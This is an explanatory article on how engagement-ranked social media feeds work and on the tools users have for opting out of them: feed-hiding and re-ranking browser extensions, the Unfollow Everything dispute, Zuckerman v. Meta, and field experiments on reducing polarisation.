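# User tools for opting out of engagement optimisation on feeds and AI assistants

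## How engagement-driven feeds work and what opting out can mean

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when they open an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). On the large platforms, software called a recommender system chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, mostly by predicting what that user will do with each one. Engagement optimisation means ranking content or designing a service to increase measured activity, such as clicks, replies and time spent. Users can opt out in several ways, from a browser extension that hides the feed to a setting the platform must provide by law. The question of how to opt out has begun to arise with AI assistants, which also adapt to what each user does.

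### From candidate posts to a ranked list

X was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail, so it is the best example. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's "For You" feed through four stages. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts they don't follow, which it finds by modelling users' interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters run before and after this step to remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that look unsafe. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

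The ranking step comes down to one line of arithmetic. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that the model predicts for every post. Most are welcome ones, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a pause to read. Four are unwelcome: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is then

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

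where each probability lies between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over all the actions. Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows those at the top. As JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August 2026 code, points out, the weights multiply forecasts about one viewer. The number of likes a post has already collected does not appear in the sum.

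Other platforms use a similar method. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who worked on Instagram's feed as engineers at Meta, write in *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) that it scores a few hundred late-stage candidates with a weighted sum of engagement predictions. The live version also multiplies some groups of terms together. According to *From Features to Transformers* (2025), LinkedIn's baseline model predicts likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and long pauses, and combines these predictions linearly.

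Estimating the probabilities in the sum is a forecasting task, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth (Li and Gao, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). In 2023 X weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1.0 and a reply at 13.5. On 13 August 2026 X published its working weights, in which copying a link counts for 40 times as much as a like (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). The same release cut the reply weight to 5.0. Instagram sets its weights partly automatically. Chen and colleagues write that online experiments tune them against a few top-level metrics, and they treat sessions and daily active users as the core measures of whether people visit and return.

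### Three posts, three orders

Suppose a feed has three candidate posts and counts only likes, reposts and replies. The probabilities below are invented. The weights for likes and reposts stay at 0.5 and 1.0, while the reply weight changes from X's 2023 value to its August 2026 value.

| Post | Age | Like | Repost | Reply | Score (reply = 13.5) | Score (reply = 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
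| Stranger's political jibe | 5 hours | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 2 hours | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Report from a local paper the user follows | 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Under the older weight, the jibe scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.06 = 0.91 and leads the feed, because a 6% chance of a reply outweighs a 60% chance of a like. Under the newer weight, the photo leads, even though the posts and the viewer are the same. A chronological feed doesn't use the scores. It shows the newest posts first, so the newspaper report is on top. If the feed also draws only on accounts the user follows, as most chronological feeds do, the jibe doesn't appear at all.

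Small adjustments after the sum can matter as much as the weights. The 2025 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75. That would have cut the jibe's score to 0.68 and put the photo first even under the older weight. Negative predictions have an even larger effect. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's running commentary on X's releases, gives the August 2026 weight of "not interested" as −43.2. A 1% chance that the viewer presses that button would subtract 0.43, more than the jibe's score in the last column.

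Real feeds are less sensitive to their weights than this toy example. When Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, switching to the August 2026 weights left the order almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one). They also tried 2,083 settings of the weights to find one that would reduce the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, but 74.3% of the settings increased it. They attribute this to the score being a sum, in which one-click reactions can always make up for replies that nobody is likely to write. These results come from a simulation, but if they carry over to live feeds, a control that lets users adjust the weights may change less than it appears to.

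It is also hard for outsiders to know which weights apply on a given day. By Mick's account, the weight for "not interested" went through five values between August and December 2026, ending at −55.72, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release.

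### What rank does to attention

A post's position in a feed can affect whether people choose to read it. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 Reddit users, who looked at screenshots of the site's popular feed and picked one to three of ten posts they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so that differences between positions could not come from the posts themselves. Posts in ranks six to ten had roughly 40% lower odds of being picked than posts in first place. Moving a post from the lower half to first place therefore raised its odds by about two thirds, while a reader's declared interest in the topic raised them by about 40%.

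A post's position seems to have influenced whether participants picked it, but only 4.6% of them named position as a reason for their choices. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be. The setting was artificial, with static pictures and the same feed for everyone. It probably understates the effect in one respect, because all ten posts were in view, whereas on a phone a post ranked two-hundredth usually gets no attention.

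### What people click and what they say they want

Engagement ranking assumes that what people do shows what they want. Economists call this revealed preference, as distinct from stated preference, which is what people say they want. If the two always agreed, users would have little reason to opt out, since the feed would already show them what they would have picked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the disagreement with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party empties the bowl, and the host, concluding that the guest loves chips, fills it again. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. In their model of scrolling, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, whose wishes count as the user's real ones. After each item the reflective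 self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item regardless with probability p. It follows that an average session runs to

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and that only the first term covers items the reflective self valued. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.9 the user goes through 19 items, ten of them worthwhile and nine out of impulse. Another user with no impulsive self at all and q of about 0.95 also goes through 19, and is glad of every one. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two people apart.

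The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe only their behaviour. The model also covers people who use a service heavily and then quit outright, since the reflective self does best to stay away once p is high enough. Engagement is not always a bad sign in the model, though. A host who refills a salad bowl is probably doing the guests a favour, and some content is similarly good for users.

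In theory, engagement ranking can depart from what users want, but how far it does so in practice is less clear. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. That extra time came with very little extra satisfaction overall, and with less satisfaction for political tweets. These results are far from showing that most users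 would be happier with the ranking off.

Relying on stated preferences has its own drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People may also give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around this by having 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for a fictional person. The participants built feeds of higher quality than an engagement-maximising one and found them more satisfying. But the researchers had screened out volunteers who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they clicked on, so the study doesn't show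 how common that gap is.

An opt-out can still be justified despite this uncertainty, because users' stated preferences do not have to be right every time. It is enough that some users know something about themselves that their clicks do not convey, and that they have some way to act on it.

### Ways of opting out

The available controls differ in which part of the machinery they touch, and most of them fit one of five types.

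| What the control does | What becomes of the score | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the feed | No ranked list reaches the screen | Third parties, or the user by deleting the app |
| Reorders the feed | Time, or weights of the user's choosing, replace the platform's weights | Platforms, third parties, sometimes the law |
| Stops using the profile | Predictions no longer depend on who is looking | Platforms, often under legal duty |
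| Limits time | Unchanged, but the session ends sooner | Platforms, phone makers, the user, some laws |
| Takes stated preferences | The user's own instructions enter the score | Platforms and third parties |

Some controls belong to two types at once. A chronological feed of followed accounts both reorders posts and avoids profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated use of personal data to infer or predict someone's interests or behaviour. A platform could also stop profiling but still rank posts by engagement, for example by how many people across the country clicked on them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed option without profiling, but it does not restrict the use of engagement as such. The distinction would matter a good deal on Instagram, where Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted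 chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking. This means that much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits and would be lost without the profile.

Third-party tools can work only with the posts and controls that a platform makes available. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that collects about 70 posts from X's For You feed, has a language model rate how strongly each one reflects values such as wisdom, and re-sorts them by weights the user has set. Like X's own ranking, it uses a weighted sum, but it scores values instead of clicks. X has already ranked those posts for engagement, and the extension cannot show a post that X left out. Developers have more freedom on Bluesky, a social network that accepts feeds built by outsiders. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) report that anyone with a Bluesky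 account can use MySky, a feed whose ranking the user can inspect and change. *Bonsai* (2025) presents a system in which users describe in writing what they want to see, a language model decides which posts fit, and users set how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

A platform's own switch has none of these technical limits. But the platform decides where the switch appears in the menus and whether it stays on after the app closes, and the platform earns money from the activity the switch is likely to reduce. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on "not interested" in the 2023 code as better than nothing, but said explicit, intuitive controls would be far better.

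### Measuring what an opt-out achieves

A control can work very well for the people who use it and still do almost nothing for the public, because so few use it. A simple product keeps the two questions apart:

effect on the population = uptake × persistence × effect on those who stay opted out

Uptake is the share of people offered a control who switch it on. Persistence is the share of these adopters who still have it on at a later date. In an invented example, a platform offers a chronological feed, 4% of users switch to it, and half of them still have it three months later. The users who keep it spend 20 fewer minutes a day on the app. The average reduction per user offered the feed is 0.04 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, a day.

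Most experiments don't measure the first factor, uptake, because researchers assign people to a chronological feed. They usually report an intention-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to a condition whether or not they complied, which estimates what would happen if everybody were switched over. Multiplying the factors also leaves out any effect on people who never opted out. If enough users left the ranked feed, authors might start writing different posts for everyone.

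Uptake depends heavily on the default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Under an opt-out rule, personalisation runs until the user refuses it, whereas an opt-in rule keeps it off until the user accepts it. Users have the same choices under both rules, but they tend to keep the default. Switching takes effort, many users reasonably assume that the default is the recommended setting, and some do not know they can change it. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations, and an earlier study in which more than half of 40 participants did not know that an algorithm curated Facebook's feed.

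Under an opt-in rule, everyone would start with the invented chronological feed. If 60% kept it, the average effect on them would probably be smaller than 20 minutes, because the 4% who looked for the switch were the people most bothered by the ranked feed. Assuming 8 minutes each, the average effect across all users would be 1 × 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 minutes a day, twelve times the earlier figure.

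## Browser extensions that remove the feed

A blunt way to opt out without leaving a platform is to hide its feed. Many people do this with a browser extension, a small program that changes how websites look or behave. News Feed Eradicator hides the feeds of Facebook and several other sites, and can show a quotation in their place. Unhook can hide YouTube's home page recommendations, the suggested videos beside the player, Shorts (short clips), comments and more. Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, searched Chrome's extension store in February 2018 for tools that help people control their Facebook use and found 50, of which 27 hid the news feed.

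### How an extension hides a feed

A browser turns a web page's code into nested elements, such as a menu, a search box and a column of posts. Each extension carries a list of web address patterns. *Rally and WebScience* (2022), a paper on browser-based research tools, explains that when the user opens a page that matches one, the browser runs the extension's "content script" inside that page. The script looks for the element that holds the feed, usually by its label or its position in the code, and then hides it with a style rule, deletes it or covers it. It also has to deal with posts that load as the user scrolls. Lyngs and colleagues built a feed-hiding extension for an experiment, and one participant sometimes glimpsed a post before the script hid it.

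These extensions hide the feed on the user's own computer. Facebook still ranks the posts and usually still sends them, so the extensions don't change its profile of the user or the posts' scores. Messages, groups, events and search still work, so users lose much less than they would by blocking the whole site.

If a platform renames or moves the feed's element when it rewrites a page, the extension's script can no longer find it, and the feed comes back until the developer publishes a fix. In Mozilla's *Reviews for News Feed Eradicator*, one user reported that the extension had worked for months on YouTube and then broke, leaving its message on top of a full set of recommended videos. Another wrote that two recent versions hid Facebook's feed only after a refresh and never hid stories. These complaints don't show how often the tool fails, because people with a broken tool are more likely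 to write a review. Security settings can also cause failures. In the experiment by Lyngs and colleagues, the changes failed for 8 of 58 participants because some Windows laptops prompted people to turn the extensions off.

Browser extensions can't remove the feed from a phone app, because the app has no web page for them to edit (Purohit, Bergram and colleagues, *Starving the Newsfeed for Social Media Detox*, 2023). A developer could write an altered version of the Instagram app, but app store policies prevent anyone from distributing it, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers. Some phone browsers accept extensions, but support is patchy. The *Unhook* page on Microsoft Edge Add-ons directs people who want to use the extension on YouTube's mobile site to Firefox on Android. When a user complained on Mozilla's site that a new version of News Feed Eradicator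 had broken it on mobile pages, the developer answered that they had never really been able to test it on mobile.

### How many people use them

The Chrome Web Store listed 200,000 users for *News Feed Eradicator* in March 2026 and 800,000 for *Unhook* a year earlier. The Edge store listed more than 100,000 additional Unhook users in April 2025. These numbers are large for small free tools, but Unhook's roughly 900,000 users are less than 0.1% of YouTube's well over a billion.

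Extension stores round their user counts, and someone with two browsers may be counted twice. The counts also don't show which features people have turned on, or how much of their viewing happens in a phone app, where the extension doesn't work. They don't measure uptake either, because nobody offers most YouTube users an extension, so people have to hear about one and look for it.

Many YouTube users want more control over their time on the site, but few mention wanting fewer recommendations. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users, of whom 40% said they were trying to take more control over how they spent time there. Another 8% planned to start within a month. Participants named 817 things they wanted to change, of which 37% were about spending less time and only about 3% were specifically about seeing fewer recommendations.

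Install counts can also overstate how many people keep using an extension. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) tested an extension that reorders posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed it. Of these, 9,386 (55%) kept it for a week, and 5,294 (31%) still had it on 10 January. These people had joined a study, and someone who seeks out Unhook to solve their own problem may well keep it longer.

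### What happens to time

Lyngs and colleagues recruited students at Oxford who felt that Facebook often distracted them, and logged their use of the site on laptops for six weeks. For the middle two weeks, one group used Facebook without the news feed. A second group had to type in why they had opened Facebook and then got reminders of that reason. The control group saw a white background instead of the usual grey.

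When students used Facebook without the feed, their average visit fell from 72 to 56 seconds and they scrolled 73% less, partly because the home page had nothing left to scroll. They opened Facebook about as often as before, and their total daily time on it did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The reminders had a larger effect, cutting median daily time from about 27 minutes to 15. But the usable logs covered only 14 students in the group without a feed, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in that group's total time. It also did not measure phone use, and 57% of that group said the change had affected how they used Facebook on their phone and laptop.

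Purohit and colleagues built a Chrome extension that emptied a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing all their friends, pages and groups. Facebook stores the list of whom a user follows with the account, so this emptied the feed in the phone app too. In June 2021 they tracked American Facebook users for a baseline week and then two weeks of treatment, measuring total time on Facebook across Chrome and the iPhone app. One group went on a "strict diet", in which the extension unfollowed anyone the user tried to follow again. A "self-regulated" group could follow people again freely, and a control group kept its feed.

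The researchers compared each person's time on Facebook in the last week with their baseline, on a logarithmic scale. The strict diet had a coefficient of −1.018, which means people on it spent roughly 64% less time on Facebook than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval: 44% to 77% less). The estimated reduction for the self-regulated group was 40%, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.022, which the researchers treat as only suggestive). They had expected the diets to work less well for compulsive users but found no sign of that.

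This study is the best evidence that removing a feed reduces use. However, only 138 of the 327 people who enrolled supplied usable phone data, and the tool may have suited those who stayed better than those who left. The median participant on the strict diet also lost only 83% of the contacts they followed, so an empty feed might have had a larger effect.

Lukoff and colleagues found nearly the opposite on YouTube. They built an Android app that played YouTube videos, and 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used three versions of it for a week each. The figures are medians.

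| Version | What the user saw | Minutes in the week | Videos started | Minutes per video | Sense of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Endless recommendations, autoplay | 117 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Focus | Search box first, recommendations off | 145 | 11 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| Switch | A toggle between the two | 107 | 11 | 9.1 | 5.4 |

With recommendations off, people started fewer videos but watched each one for longer, and their total time went up, which surprised the researchers. One explanation is that people who search for a video are more likely to find one they want to finish.

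The extra 28 minutes are limited evidence. The app had no access to YouTube's personalised recommendations, so Explore showed generally popular videos instead. The app also added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. Explore may therefore have been easier to stop using than YouTube. Participants had been spending a median of 87 minutes a day in the YouTube app, and they were free to go back to it. Still, someone who installs Unhook to save time may end up watching different videos for just as long.

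### Control, satisfaction and what people miss

The Focus week in the SwitchTube study suggests that people can feel more in control without spending less time. Lukoff and colleagues call the difference in control between Explore and Focus significant, which is consistent with their test statistic (Z = 2.71) but not with their printed p-value (0.14). An earlier study, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), similarly found that users often felt endless recommendations took away their sense of control. One SwitchTube participant realised only in the Focus week how much autoplay had kept them watching.

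The Oxford students disagreed about whether removing the feed gave them more control. Many said in interviews that it helped them stick to what they had come to do. But scores on a questionnaire about overuse tended to fall in all three groups, including the one that got only a white background. Taking part in a study about distraction may have been enough to make people think about their habits.

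Satisfaction depended heavily on whether people could undo the change. In Purohit and colleagues' experiment, 56% of people on the strict diet made negative comments about the experience, compared with 21% of the self-regulated group and 23% of the control group. SwitchTube's toggle improved satisfaction and helped people use the app in line with their goals, though it always came in the third week, when they already knew both modes. They used the toggle a median of 8.5 times. Many searched in Focus mode first and turned on recommendations once they had found a video, so they mainly wanted to avoid the home page.

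Some of the losses were serious. One participant in the Facebook study missed a friend's memorial service because the posts about the death never reached them. Another, who was trying to sell things in Facebook groups, had to search for the messages by hand, and others lost touch with relatives who lived far away. Several Oxford students also worried about missing out, and some checked the feed on their phones to catch up. Others found they missed very little, and one decided after two weeks that they didn't need Facebook at all. A few people in the control group also complained of seeing fewer posts, although the extension hadn't changed their feeds.

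None of these experiments shows whether removing a feed makes people happier in the long run. Lyngs and colleagues cite a larger trial by Allcott and others, in which 580 people deactivated Facebook for four weeks and reported higher well-being. Deactivation also removes messages and groups, so the feed's share of that effect is unknown. The evidence is also getting old, and more recent extension experiments, such as the one by Stray and colleagues, have tended to reorder feeds instead of removing them.

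### Unfollow Everything

Louis Barclay, a developer based in Britain who co-wrote the 2023 Facebook study, came up with the method of emptying the feed at its source. In *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because I Help People Use It Less*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, he recalls spending hours unfollowing his friends, groups and pages one by one. He remained friends with everyone and could still visit their profiles, but his news feed was empty. In July 2020 he released Unfollow Everything, a free Chrome extension that automated the process, and thousands of people used it.

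An extension of this kind acts on the user's account. The one in the 2023 study used the user's Facebook login token to fetch the list of everyone they followed, then sent Facebook a separate unfollow request for each name. A list of 300 took between 5 and 15 minutes. Because the unfollows changed the account itself, they carried over to phones and did not depend on the layout of the page. Facebook's terms of service forbid outside software from operating people's accounts in this way.

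In July 2021 Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a letter accusing him of enabling "mass following and unfollowing", as Innovation Village's *Facebook Bans Developer Louis Barclay Behind Unfollow Everything Tool* reports. The company disabled his Facebook and Instagram accounts and demanded that he never again make a tool that interacts with any of its services. Barclay thought he had a case, but he took the extension down because if he had lost in a British court, he would have had to pay Facebook's costs as well as his own.

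Emptying a feed by unfollowing friends might work less well today. It removes only posts from accounts the user follows, and by 2023 Purohit and colleagues were already citing reports that Facebook planned to show more posts from strangers.

### Zuckerman v. Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a successor called Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would also let users donate data to a study of its effects. He expected Meta, Facebook's parent company, to threaten him as it had threatened Barclay. On 1 May 2024 the Knight Institute sued Meta on his behalf to settle whether he could legally release the tool before he did so.

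The suit relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects those who give other people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. In a brief with two other organisations, the digital-rights group EFF (2024) argued that this would cover Zuckerman, because he would count as the provider of an "interactive computer service" and his tool would restrict access to posts that its users found objectionable. If so, Meta could not win damages from him for breach of contract or under the federal and Californian computer-access laws. As a fallback, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Complaint* (2024) asked the court to declare that the tool broke neither Meta's terms nor those laws.

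Zuckerman's Section 230 argument is plausible but far from certain. Few people would call a friend's holiday photos objectionable in the ordinary sense, so much depends on how far the law leaves that judgement to the user. Meta replied that its terms ban automated access and that Section 230 does not cancel a contract. Techdirt's *Meta Tells Court Section 230 Shouldn’t Empower Users And Third Party Apps* (2024), which strongly supports Zuckerman, concedes that a win would prevent Meta only from taking legal action against the tool, not from blocking it by technical means.

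On 22 November 2024, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* without deciding any of these questions (Corley, 2024). She ruled that the case was not ripe, meaning that there was no concrete dispute yet for a court to decide. Zuckerman had only an outline of the program, and Meta had never contacted him about it. His lawyers argued that the details of the code didn't matter because the dispute was about what the tool would do. Corley answered that "the dispute must be about this tool, not a tool". Meta's treatment of Barclay and other developers also did not show that it would sue Zuckerman.

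Zuckerman had hoped for a ruling before he built and released the tool, but the dismissal meant he had to build it first. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he may sue again, and the law professor Eric Goldman doubted in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that it would settle the matter. Two years later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page lists the case as concluded, with the dismissal as its final event. Whether Section 230 protects such a tool is still an open question.

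### Security and the right to change one's own screen

Facebook has denied that it objects to people using its products less. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Ventures that the company had its own unfollow tool (*Facebook Bans Unfollow Everything Developer For Life*, 2021). Facebook said it objected to Barclay's extension because it "accessed and altered people's accounts through automated means", which could be risky in the wrong hands.

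A program that can unfollow friends with a user's login could probably read private messages or post in the user's name. Even an extension that only hides posts may be able to read them. The one that Stray and colleagues built sent the text of people's feeds to the researchers' server, as the experiment required, and a dishonest developer could do the same in secret. Goldman raised privacy and security concerns about Zuckerman's plan because it combined an unfollowing tool with a data collection project. Barclay says that, outside the Swiss study, the only Facebook data his extension reported was the share of a user's contacts they still followed.

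The counterargument is that users are entitled to decide what appears on their own screens. Everyone who installed Unfollow Everything could have unfollowed everything by hand with Facebook's own buttons, and the extension only saved them hours of clicking. EFF argues that people should be free to delegate such choices to software they trust, and that such tools can also protect their privacy.

Security is a good reason for a platform to inspect extensions, limit what they can access and block those that steal data. It is a weaker reason to ban a developer from ever making another tool, especially when the company earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. A platform worried mainly about outside software could offer its own button to unfollow everyone, which would let people empty their feeds without sharing their login with a third party.

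## Browser extensions that re-rank the feed

Some extensions keep the feed but reorder its posts. A user could then see fewer political insults without losing touch with friends and groups. The best evidence on these tools comes from two field experiments during the 2024 US election campaign. Both tested whether re-ranking could reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other.

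### How re-ranking works

Most feed-hiding extensions edit a page after the browser has loaded it, but a re-ranking extension can reorder posts before the page receives them. When someone opens X, the page requests posts from X's server and gets back a batch of about 35. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* explains how an extension can intercept that batch by replacing the browser function that the page uses to request it. The extension holds back the server's reply, sends the posts to a scoring program, and then gives the page the reordered batch. The page displays the posts as though X had sent them in that order.

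The scoring program can be as simple as a list of keywords, but a language model can judge subtler qualities, such as whether a post expresses contempt for the other party. The guide's example is an experiment on X in which a small model picked out the political posts and OpenAI's GPT scored only those. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay, probably because later batches loaded in the background while people were reading.

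Moving a post down is fairly easy. The extension removes it and reinserts it lower in the feed once the user has scrolled far enough. Moving posts up is harder, because the extension starts with only the posts the platform sent. It can fetch more by simulating scrolling, or insert posts from elsewhere. Inserted posts need like and share buttons that work, so copying real posts from another feed is simplest.

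Stray and colleagues' extension re-ranked 50 posts at a time on X and Reddit, but they found that Facebook sends posts in groups of five. Waiting for 50 would have taken too long, so they re-ranked the first ten and then fetched another 35 in the background. They left advertisements in place, along with photos and videos that had no text for a model to process.

### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make people colder towards the other party. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose For You feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan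 violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the participant's politics. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

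| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved or added per user per day | 85 on average (median 22) | 11 on average (median 5) |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
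| Anger while browsing (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

A shift of two degrees is small, although Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in affective polarisation in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than estimated. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Adding a few hostile posts a day had about as large an effect as moving nearly all such posts out of sight, which suggests that a tool might achieve little if it only reduces how many of them users see.

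Participants also felt less angry and less sad while browsing when the extension moved hostile posts down, but these differences did not show up in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had been careful to avoid censorship: "We didn't remove anything". Someone who kept scrolling would eventually reach the posts the extension had moved down.

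The evidence on engagement is less settled. The 2024 version of the paper reported no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. It also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If so, a platform might lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones. But The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the version *Science* published, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

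The experiment altered feeds only on X's website, for one week in the run-up to an election. It does not show whether the warmer feelings lasted more than a day.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms and selected three entries with help from a panel of academics. They also added two algorithms of their own, which used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two arms of the study.

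| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration |
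| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one ranker, which worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay. The sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. They filled in a survey when they joined, and the researchers invited them to take two more, one just before the November 2024 election and one just before the January 2025 inauguration. Only 3,739 people answered the last one.

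The experiment lasted six months, but the rankers ran for less time. The two bridging rankers started on 6 September. Software delays held back the other three until early October on X and Reddit, and until 21 October on Facebook. By the last survey, people had used an altered feed for three to four months, or slightly less than three on Facebook in some arms.

Across the five rankers, affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The researchers measured it with an index that combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this to two and a half years of rising polarisation.

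The thermometer result is weaker than the one for the whole index. Its standard error of 0.79 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.0 to +0.1 degrees, which just includes zero. About half of the fall in polarisation seems to come from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, although neither half is statistically significant on its own. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 measures only warmth towards the other party.

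The reported changes in active time were also small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X on their computers, so the changes were roughly 7% to 11%. The researchers do not know why time on X rose, but they take the increase as a sign that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

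People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01). The index behind this figure is based on whether people said that, in the last two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives two possible reasons. The team did not test the rankers with users beforehand, and news about the other party may just be depressing.

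The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of current news did not improve, even among people who got the Add News ranker, which was meant to increase it. Trust in other people rose slightly.

### What the averages hide

The five rankers made quite different changes, and some of their effects had opposite signs. In this table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

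| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
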